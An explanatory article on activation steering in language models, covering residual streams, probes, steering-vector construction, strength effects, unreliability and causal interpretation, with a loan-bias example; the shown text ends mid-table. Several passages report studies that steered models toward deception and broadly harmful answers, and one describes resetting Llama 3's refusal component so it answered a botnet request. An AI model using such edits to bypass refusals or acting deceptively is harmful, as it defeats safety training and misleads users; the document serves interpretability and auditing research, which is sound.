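# Amplifying hidden risk signals in language models by adding vectors to their activations, and testing whether the effect is causal

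## Background: hidden states, directions and steering

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs. Researchers developed it in 2022 and 2023, mostly to control models, for example by making them more truthful or less toxic. The internal state may also contain a *latent risk signal*, which is information associated with biased or unsafe behaviour that does not show in the outputs. Researchers can use steering as a test by adding more of this signal and checking whether the behaviour appears.

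### From text to prediction

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. One run from input to probabilities is a *forward pass*. The model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout.

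Almost all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the arithmetic in a way that later work on steering adopted. Every token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for it. The layers do not replace this vector. They read it, compute something from it and add the result. For one token at layer l:

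h′ = h(l−1) + attention output

h(l) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running sum is the *residual stream*. Its value for one token at one layer, h(l), is the *hidden state*, or activation. A hidden state has a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

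Because attention only carries information forward, the last token is the one position whose hidden state can draw on the whole text. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as the reason for recording hidden states there, and many other studies do the same.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state (the step LN below) and multiplies it by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix W_U. The product is one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In symbols:

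probabilities = softmax(LN(h(L)) · W_U)

where L is the number of the last layer. Everything between the embedding and this line happens through addition to the stream, which is why steering is possible at all. A vector that a researcher adds reaches the later layers in the same way as one that a layer added.

### Concepts as directions

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The individual numbers need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for directions in the space rather than single coordinates.

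The classic example of a meaningful direction comes from the word vectors of the early 2010s, before transformers. The step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces how this observation grew into the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in two new papers in 2022 and in 447 in 2025.

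The evidence that features are directions is mixed. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. The strong version of the hypothesis, that *all* features are directions, has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and gender, among others. Lee and colleagues object that this version can't be refuted, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. They want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. That seems right for steering too, because finding a direction for political leaning in the middle layers of one model is poor evidence that another model has a direction for race.

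Directions also overlap. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi et al., 2025) discusses the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If so, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and steering along one also changes others.

### Reading a hidden state

Researchers usually detect a property from hidden states with a *probe*, a simple classifier. They label hidden states from texts with and without the property, then fit a vector θ and a threshold so that the dot product of θ with a state is above the threshold for one group and below it for the other. The probe's accuracy on texts not used for fitting measures how well it separates the two groups.

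A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how its target is defined. Lee and colleagues recount work on a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the target was whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model already contained the information in a form that the first probes didn't capture, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a signal.

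A successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the later layers use it. It also doesn't guarantee a usable direction for steering. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a linear classifier can separate classes even when no single consistent direction moves a state from one class to the other.

The *logit lens* needs no training. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. One takes the hidden state from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the last:

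softmax(LN(h(l)) · W_U), with l smaller than L

*What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that the result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. It also cites experiments in which such readings revealed facts that a model was instructed to keep secret, so middle layers can hold content that the final output suppresses.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives poor predictions on several model families, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model, and that on GPT-Neo it is biased toward some words until the very end of the network. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a small correction for each layer that translates its states into the format of the last layer.

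### The basic intervention

Steering writes to the hidden state instead of reading it. In its simplest form:

new state = old state + α · v

Here v is the *steering vector* and α, the *scaling coefficient*, sets the strength. A negative α pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction. The vector usually comes from comparing hidden states on two kinds of text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) stresses a weakness of the formula. For a given α, the push is the same whether the text already shows a lot of the behaviour or none, so the model can end up showing quite different amounts of the behaviour.

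The researcher also has to choose a layer and the token positions at which to add the vector. Middle layers tend to work best. Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem, since the mathematical results on linear structure cover only the last layer. Some experiments add the vector at every position in the text, some only at the start, and some only at the positions after the user's prompt, where the model is writing its answer. Two studies that both report "steering at layer 13" may therefore have added the vector at different positions.

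*Fine-tuning*, the usual way to change a trained model, continues its training on new examples, which changes the weights. Steering does not change the weights, so the model computes as it did before once the researcher stops adding the vector.

### Where steering came from

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the term "steering vectors" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They tested whether adding a vector to the activations of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, could make it produce a given sentence word for word. For each sentence, they started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, without changing the model's weights. Vectors added in the middle layers reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text. The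 score was 34 at the embedding and under 7 just before the output.

So a small addition in the right place could determine a whole sentence. Successful steering is also weak evidence of what the model would otherwise have written, because the search found vectors for sentences from film dialogue, novels, news and Wikipedia. A second experiment was closer to later practice. The team subtracted the average vector for 100 negative restaurant and shop reviews from the average for 100 positive ones, and used the difference to reverse the sentiment of new sentences.

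Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, removed the need for the search, which had taken the most computation. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first. Adding the difference to the model's hidden states changed a continuation of "I hate you because" from abuse to a declaration of love. At the best layer of a larger GPT-2, adding a vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Turner and colleagues also suspected that editing activations might bring out abilities that no prompt does, an early form of the idea that steering can reveal a model's abilities as well as control its behavior.

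*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on the model's internal activations were about 40 percentage points more accurate at telling true answers from false ones than the model's own answers were. Li and colleagues then ranked the attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention part, by how well probes on them worked, and shifted the activations of only the best ones towards truth during generation. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%, though stronger shifts made the answers less helpful. Li and colleagues thus linked probing to steering, using probes to choose where to intervene and the intervention to test whether the signal could change the output.

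In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built a general research programme on this link. They distinguished reading a model's activations from controlling them, and applied both to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and other safety topics. They wrote that reading alone establishes a correlation, and that a causal claim needs an experiment that stimulates or suppresses the activity and compares the result with a baseline.

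Most later experiments build on contrastive activation addition. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; often cited as Rimsky et al., after Panickssery's earlier surname) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. Averaging the differences in activations across pairs gives the steering vector and cancels much of what is specific to any one question. The team added the vector at every position after the prompt and tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 chat models, which had already gone through safety training.

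On the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the probability was 0.63 without steering and fell whether the vector was added or subtracted, to 0.60 and 0.56. Researchers label a vector after the behavior they meant their examples to show, but its effect on the model doesn't always match the label.

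### An example: fair decisions, separated applicants

Suppose a bank uses a language model to judge loan applications. An audit finds that Black and white applicants with the same finances get the same decisions. A researcher then finds that the hidden states at a middle layer separate the two groups almost perfectly. When she multiplies the average difference between the groups' hidden states by a large α and adds it to the hidden states at that layer, approvals fall.

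Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, asked eight models to name the gender of people in short descriptions, half of which had their explicitly gendered words replaced with neutral ones. The position of a hidden state along a gender vector tracked how far the model's answer leaned male or female, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.98. Subtracting each state's component along that vector reduced the lean in all eight models, in one of them from 0.65 to 0.02 on the study's bias score. Unlike in the loan example, the signal was already visible in the outputs before the intervention. In the loan example, the evidence that the signal can affect the outputs has to come entirely from the intervention.

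The researcher has learned that the model's decisions respond to a push of this size along this vector, but not that the model was already biased. The later layers may have ignored or cancelled the signal at its ordinary strength, in which case race had no influence on any decision the bank actually made. The average difference may also contain neighbourhood, income or writing style along with race. And perhaps any vector of that length would have made the model reject more people. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) argues more generally that a change in behaviour after steering is not enough to establish its cause, which may be the intended concept, an artefact of how the vector was made, or plain disruption. The researcher would need further tests to distinguish these possibilities before she could say that she had amplified a hidden racial bias rather than produced one.

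## How a vector is made from data and what adding it does

The texts the researcher averages and what she subtracts from the average determine whether the vector in the loan example represents only race. The subtraction matters most when the signal is weak, because most of the average hidden state is then unrelated to the signal.

### Building the vector

The simplest construction is the dataset mean vector. The researcher runs the model on each of the n texts in a dataset, records the hidden state at the last token of one layer, and averages:

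m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use this vector in a method called Manipulating Data Features (MDF). To predict what training on a set of texts would do to a model, they compute m from the texts, without subtracting anything, and add α · m to the hidden states of a model that has never trained on them. They hypothesise that m contains both the features the dataset is meant to teach and weaker features behind unintended behaviour, and that the two are entangled. One advantage of the method is that it needs only the training data, so a researcher doesn't have to know which behaviour she is looking for, as she would to write pairs of positive and negative examples.

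The trouble with m is that the hidden states of quite different texts resemble one another. In many models they lie in a cloud well away from zero, so they share a large component. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each hidden state as a sum:

hᵢ = aᵢ · f + b + eᵢ

Here f is the direction for the behaviour that the dataset displays, aᵢ is how strongly text i shows it, b is the component common to all text, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to text i. If the peculiarities are independent and average out to zero, the mean of a large dataset approaches a · f + b, where a is the average strength. Mean-centring estimates b from ordinary text and subtracts it:

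centred mean = m(dataset) − m(ordinary text) ≈ a · f

To see how much b matters, Jorgensen and colleagues took 200 short stories in each of three genres and applied the logit lens to the vectors from layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. Without centring, the top five tokens were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph". Centring also improved steering. On six small tasks, such as naming a country's capital, accuracy was 29.2% with the uncentred mean added at layer 15 of GPT-J-6B and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the gain came from two of the tasks, and centring did not help at every layer. The common component was much smaller in Llama 2 than in GPT-J, so the benefit of centring probably depends on the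 model.

Centring leaves everything that sets the dataset apart from ordinary text. For a set of insurance letters with a slight bias, that includes the letter format and the insurance vocabulary as well as the bias. A contrast vector can remove these by subtracting a matched set:

d = m(set A) − m(set B)

If set B contains the same letters without the bias, the format and vocabulary cancel along with b. Any other difference between the two sets stays in the vector. In practice, set B can be a loose match. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) tried two versions of set B in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, one with texts that express the opposite concept and one with texts that the model wrote from an empty prompt. The second is close to mean-centring.

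A contrast vector also gives every text in a set the same weight, although some show the concept far more strongly than others. The weighted mean difference, which Cyberey and colleagues developed for their gender vectors, takes the weights from the model's own predictions. Each text gets a disparity score:

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

where P is the probability of such a word coming next. Texts with a score above 0.05 form set A, those below −0.05 form set B, and the rest are neutral, with average hidden state h₀. For set A the method computes

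u(A) = Σ s · (h − h₀) / Σ s

and likewise for set B. It then scales both vectors to length 1 and subtracts the second from the first. The scaling is what makes h₀ matter. Without it, h₀ would appear equally in both averages and drop out of the difference.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the position of a hidden state along this vector correlated at 0.98 with the lean in the model's answers, compared with 0.84 for the plain contrast vector. Removing the component along this vector cut the bias score from 0.65 to 0.32, while doing the same with the plain contrast vector only cut it to 0.60. On Ministral 8B, however, the plain contrast vector did slightly better. If a hidden signal never makes the model's predictions lean either way, every text counts as neutral and there is nothing to weight. The method therefore suits a signal that shows in the outputs on some texts, when a researcher wants to look for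 it in texts where it doesn't show.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, the component common to all text and the risk signal. The mean state is (10, 0.3) for a dataset and (10, 0.1) for ordinary text, and the model's state on a test prompt is also (10, 0.1). Subtracting the ordinary mean from the dataset mean gives the contrast vector (0, 0.2). This example leaves out the dataset's intended content.

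| α | State plus α · dataset mean | Risk-to-common ratio | State plus α · contrast | Risk-to-common ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, −0.2) | undefined | (10, −0.1) | −0.01 |
| 0 | (10, 0.1) | 0.01 | (10, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| 1 | (20, 0.4) | 0.02 | (10, 0.3) | 0.03 |
| 4 | (50, 1.3) | 0.026 | (10, 0.9) | 0.09 |
| 9 | (100, 2.8) | 0.028 | (10, 1.9) | 0.19 |

Adding the dataset mean once raises the ratio from 0.01 to 0.02. Increasing α further raises it by less and less, because each addition also adds more of the common component. The ratio can't exceed 0.03, the dataset's own ratio, however large α is. Adding the contrast vector once raises the ratio to 0.03, and larger multiples can raise it further.

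Subtracting the dataset mean (α = −1) removes the common component. If a researcher does this to test whether the behaviour reverses, any change could therefore come from the loss of that component.

The ratio matters more than the risk coordinate because a transformer normalises the hidden state to a standard size before each attention or MLP step, so (20, 0.4) becomes roughly (10, 0.2). Adding the mean of ordinary text would give (20, 0.2), which doubles the original risk coordinate, but the next step would receive the same input as before.

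This is a toy, and normalisation is also one of the places where real networks depart from it. Since each step works on a rescaled input, its output has a limited size. When it joins a state that a large vector has inflated, it makes up a smaller share of the total than it normally would. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove where this leads when α grows without limit and the vector is present at every position of the prompt. The final scores approach

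LN(v) · W_U

which contains the steering vector v but nothing from the prompt. With the dataset mean, every prompt would end up with the same output. With the contrast vector, the state would become almost pure risk signal with no common component, which no actual text produces. Having no ceiling is therefore only an advantage up to a point.

Real networks also have many layers, and MDF adds a mean vector at each one. These additions accumulate unless later layers cancel them, so α = 1 can amount to more than a single doubling. The common component also varies with depth. In GPT-2 XL, Jorgensen and colleagues found that it was small at first and grew over the first few layers. Wang and colleagues report repetitive nonsense once α reaches about 3 in either direction, so a real network can keep working at α = −1, even though that value empties the toy state.

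### Three operations called amplification

Researchers use "amplify" for three different changes to a hidden state. Let v be a vector of length 1, and let c be the state's component along v, measured from a neutral point h₀.

- **Adding a constant:** h′ = h + αv. The component c becomes c + α.
- **Multiplying what is there:** h′ = h + λcv. The component becomes (1 + λ)c.
- **Resetting, then adding:** h′ = (h − ρv) + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v. The component becomes λ, whatever it was before.

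With both coefficients set to 0.5, the results are:

| Component before | After adding | After multiplying | After resetting and adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Of the three operations, only multiplication amplifies in the ordinary sense of the word, because it leaves the hidden state unchanged when the input carries no signal. The other two supply a signal that wasn't there. If one of them makes a model reject a loan application whose hidden state held no racial signal, the rejection comes from a signal the researcher introduced.

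This method depends heavily on the neutral point, however. Cyberey and colleagues used multiplication with λ = −1, which removes the component, and applied a vector made from one set of sentences to a new task, filling in a missing pronoun. On the small model Qwen-1.8B, the component still tracked the model's bias, with a correlation of 0.82. But most sentences had a component on the female side of zero, including many where the model preferred a male pronoun, so the correction fell short for those sentences. Strengthening it to λ = −1.5 didn't help, but measuring the component from the average hidden state of a sample of the new sentences did. With that change, setting λ = −2, which by the formula turns c into −c, produced a mirror image of the original bias scores.

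*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that this problem is general. Typical hidden states are far from zero, and the typical level of a behaviour isn't zero either, yet many steering methods treat the zero vector as the state in which the behaviour is absent. The paper therefore describes the component as an affine function of the state, meaning a linear function plus a constant, where the constant sets the neutral point. For refusal, it uses the average state when the model doesn't refuse as the neutral point, and it scales the vector so that a coefficient of 1 corresponds to the average state when the model does refuse.

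In the paper's examples from Llama 3 8B, resetting to 0 led the model to answer a request for help with building a botnet, and resetting to 1 led it to refuse advice on a career change. Plain addition didn't give this control. With a coefficient of 0, which means no intervention, the model refused the botnet request and answered the career question. With a coefficient of 1, it refused both. Resetting was also imperfect, and worked best at −0.5 and 1.5, slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. A wrong neutral point did more serious damage in a recurrent network, which has a different design from a transformer. Removing the refusal component relative to zero produced strings of digits and word fragments, but the text was readable once the neutral point was corrected.

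*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses the resetting form to audit models for gender and racial bias in decisions such as lending. Resetting gives every applicant the same starting point along the vector, which makes the model's responses comparable across applicants, but it also removes the signal that each application contained. The result shows how the decision would vary with the concept, but gives little information about how much the concept was affecting the decision for any one applicant.

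### Small doses

For small α there is a simple approximation. Let S be a behaviour score, meaning a number computed from the model's output, such as the probability of rejecting an application. Then

S(h + αv) ≈ S(h) + α · (∇S · v)

The gradient ∇S lists how fast S changes with each coordinate of the hidden state. Its dot product with v multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Adding v has a large effect on S if v is long, S is sensitive to the hidden state at that layer, and v points in a direction that S is sensitive to.

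In the toy example, the dataset mean works almost as well as the contrast vector at small doses. At α = 0.1, it raises the risk-to-common ratio to 0.0118, compared with 0.0120 for the contrast vector. The dataset mean includes the mean of ordinary text, which points in the same direction as the test state. Adding that part changes only the size of the state, and normalisation undoes the change, leaving only the effect of the contrast.

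On real prompts, the test state won't be so exactly aligned with the common component, so the common component will have an effect of its own. Because the component is large, that effect is hard to ignore. If the gradient were (0.05, 1), the dataset mean's dot product with it would be 0.8, with 0.5 coming from the common component and 0.3 from the risk signal. A larger response to a vector is therefore not evidence that the vector contains a larger risk signal.

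In their 2026 audit, Cyberey and colleagues define a model's sensitivity to a concept as this dot product. They estimate it by steering at eleven strengths between −1 and 1 and fitting a straight line to the outputs. They scale the vector so that this range of strengths matches the range of the signal in ordinary examples. The slope of the line equals the dot product only if the outputs change almost linearly with steering strength over the whole range.

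### Large doses

The approximation fails at large α, most obviously because a probability can't go above 1. The probabilities of single words change in more complicated ways. Suppose the model chooses between "table", "sad" and "despair", with scores of 4, 1 and −2, and each unit of α adds 0, 1 and 2 to these scores.

| α | P("table") | P("sad") | P("despair") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
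| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Someone who tracked only "sad" would see an effect at α = 3 and none at α = 6. A word's probability rises while its score grows faster than the average across all words, weighted by their current probabilities. As α increases, the fastest-growing words gain probability, which raises the average growth rate. The other words' probabilities start to fall, one after another, as the average exceeds their own growth rates. The combined probability of "sad" and "despair" keeps rising in an S-shaped curve.

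Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering has this pattern in a simplified model with no layers and no normalisation. In their mathematics, the α at which a word peaks depends on the prompt, so one value of α can be past the peak for one prompt and short of it for another. They also derive the cost. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rises for small α by

½ · V · α²

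where V is the average variance of the words' growth rates. The formula has no term proportional to α, so steering in either direction makes the predictions worse. It also implies that small doses are cheap: halving α roughly halves the effect on behaviour but cuts the damage to a quarter.

Their experiments on eleven real language models largely agreed. Cross-entropy was U-shaped around α = 0 and flattened out at large α, as expected if the output no longer depends on the prompt. When the team steered towards "depression" at α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "sadness" and "despair". The share of answers that showed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, although in some cases punctuation marks dominated the output and the text degenerated.

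*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows how quickly answers become incoherent as steering gets stronger. The study steered Qwen3.5-27B towards broadly harmful behaviour on 313 requests from a safety benchmark. At α = 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one met the study's criterion for misalignment. At α = 3, 63 were coherent, and at α = 5 just 4. Measured misalignment was low under weak steering because the model still gave its usual answers, and low under very strong steering because it gave almost no coherent answers. A researcher who tested only α = 5 could wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden harmful tendency.

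The hidden state can keep moving in the intended direction while the text gets worse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports this for Qwen3.6-27B. When steering was applied uniformly, displacement along the honesty and compassion vectors grew steadily with the coefficient, but cross-entropy rose at higher coefficients and coherence dropped.

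A common explanation is that the hidden states of real text occupy only a small, curved part of the space, and a large push moves the state outside it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases a theory of steering on this idea. In the theory, a stronger push lowers a "validity" factor, and the language model's general capability falls with it. The theory assumes this decline, though the decline fits what happens to the text. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers more direct evidence. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the middle, where no day lies. The study found that steering in a straight line passes through regions far from natural behaviour and produces less natural outputs, while steering along the curve stays close to natural behaviour.

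Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, ran the broadest test of steering strength across behaviours. They made contrast vectors for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, and talking like a pirate or Marie Curie, and tried coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. As the coefficient grew, the trait score typically rose to a peak at a low to moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

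Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply telling the same model what to be:

| Behaviours | Trait score with steering | Trait score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can bring out dispositions a model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life. That would help in looking for hidden tendencies, but the evidence is less clear than the table suggests. In the experiment that varied the coefficient, persona types reached some of the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment peaked lower, which is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Average coherence was also only 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompts. One of the largest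 gains, over 60 points, was for hallucination, meaning made-up content. A model that writes less coherently may well make more things up, so part of that gain could come from damage to the model rather than a latent trait.

### Why some vectors are unreliable

Adding a vector can have opposite effects on different inputs, and an average can hide this. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many datasets, adding the vector moved the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the inputs. The study calls these inputs anti-steerable. Irrelevant features of the questions explained some of the variation between inputs, even though the researchers had balanced the answer options when they built the vectors.

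*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked for the causes of this unreliability in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions. Adding the vector moved about a third of all samples in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the training examples predicted how well a dataset's vector would work.

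The steering vector is an average of pairwise differences. On datasets where these differences pointed in similar directions, the vector had larger effects and moved fewer samples the wrong way. This is because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the vector shorter. If they all pointed the same way, the average would be as long as a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average on the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones, where the differences had largely cancelled.

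The other predictor is separation, which is how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the vector relative to the spread within each group. When the groups overlap, no single shift in the activations works well for most of the samples.

Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). This result may be compatible with Braun's, despite appearing to conflict with it. Bas and Novak measured separation as the gap between positive and negative examples without dividing by the spread, and two widely scattered groups can have a large gap but still overlap a lot. They also scored open-ended answers, whereas Braun measured the scores of two answer options.

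The number of examples also matters. Braun compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, which somewhat inflates the similarity. Bas and Novak found that vectors made from more examples could be added with larger coefficients before quality collapsed, though they illustrate this with a single persona, a vegan.

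A vector can be stable without being reliable. When Braun began each question with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, ten pairs were enough to fix the direction for most datasets, but these vectors steered no better than the others. Stability is even weaker evidence of reliability for a dataset mean. In the toy example, the dataset mean and the mean of ordinary text have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although one has three times the risk signal of the other. Their common component alone accounts for this similarity, so a high similarity between means from different samples wouldn't show that the researcher had measured the risk signal accurately.

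Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86, but their average effects were similar. They tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, which suggests that how well steering works depends largely on the behaviour itself. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less. A behaviour can thus have several quite different steering vectors, so finding one that works doesn't show that it is the direction the model itself uses.

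*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tries to predict how steerable a direction is from its relation to other features. The directions come from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break hidden states down into many candidate features. Measuring how closely other features crowd around a direction helped predict its steerability. Measuring how often features were active together did not help, at least on the small set of texts in the study. Crowding seems to matter relative to other directions in the same autoencoder, so a researcher can't use the same fixed threshold for every autoencoder.

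## What it means to say that a hidden signal causes behaviour

In the loan example, adding a contrast vector for race lowered approvals, so the researcher might report that a hidden racial signal causes rejections. That statement could mean several things, and good evidence for one meaning can be poor evidence for another.

### Five claims

| Claim | Meaning in the loan example | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
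| Readable | The hidden states contain information about race | Test a probe on new applications and compare it with a probe trained on random labels |
| Steerable | Adding the race vector changes decisions | Run the same applications with and without the edit |
| Specific | The change comes from this vector and not from disturbance in general | Add other vectors of the same length |
| Used | The race signal affects decisions in ordinary, unedited runs | Replace the signal's value with the value from another applicant's run and leave the rest of the state alone |
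| Predictive | The signal in a training set shows what a model would learn from it | Record the prediction, train the model and compare |

A signal can be readable, steerable and specific without the model using it. For example, the race component c of the hidden state might be 1 for one group of applicants and −1 for the other, so a probe separates them perfectly. One neuron in a later layer outputs max(0, c − 5), and the approval score falls as this output rises. In ordinary runs c is never above 1, so the neuron outputs 0 for everyone. Adding 10 to c raises it to 11 or 9, so the neuron outputs 6 or 4 and approvals fall. Adding vectors of the same length at right angles to the race direction has no effect. Race therefore passes the first three tests in the table, even though it did not affect any of the bank's decisions.

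A signal can predict behaviour without causing it. For example, a signal in a training set could predict how the trained model behaves only because the texts that carry the signal share a style, and the model learns the behaviour from that style. A signal may also affect a model's behaviour now but fail to predict its later behaviour, because further training would remove the signal.

### What a steering experiment measures

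With S again the probability of rejecting an application, the effect of adding αv is a difference between two expected outcomes:

effect of the edit = E[S | do(h ← h + αv)] − E[S | no edit]

E stands for the average over applications and, if the model picks its words at random, over repeated answers. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than just observes. The notation comes from causal inference, and *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses it to describe steering.

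This is a true experimental effect, because a language model can process the same application twice, once with the edit and once without, and nothing else has to differ. If the average decision changes, the edit caused the change. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers need randomisation to make the two groups comparable.

The contribution of the natural signal is a different quantity:

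natural contribution = E[S | no edit] − E[S | do(signal ← neutral value)]

In the neuron example, the effect of the edit is large and the natural contribution is zero. Similarly, if touching a battery to a doorbell wire makes the bell ring, that shows that current in the wire can ring the bell. But the bell would ring whether or not the button by the door uses that wire, so learning about the button requires pressing it.

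Doan and colleagues list conditions under which a researcher could work out the effect of an edit from ordinary runs alone. One is that the edited state has a nonzero probability of occurring given the prompt. But a model computes a single hidden state for a given prompt and position, so even a small edit breaks this condition. A researcher therefore can't work out the edit's effect from ordinary runs without further assumptions.

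### Reading and causing come apart

Researchers questioned what probes show before steering was developed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines whether an accurate probe reads a property from the hidden states or just learns the task itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed, random tag. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

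| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar, since the same kind of network did almost as well on meaningless tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. To use a control task in the loan example, the researcher would have to attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as an occupation, because no probe can predict a random label for an application that wasn't in its training data.

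Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information. They trained a linear probe on the final hidden states of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and deleted the directions the probe used. They repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer. Before they removed anything, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

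| Property | Guessing the commonest answer | Probe | Words correct after removal | Words correct after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
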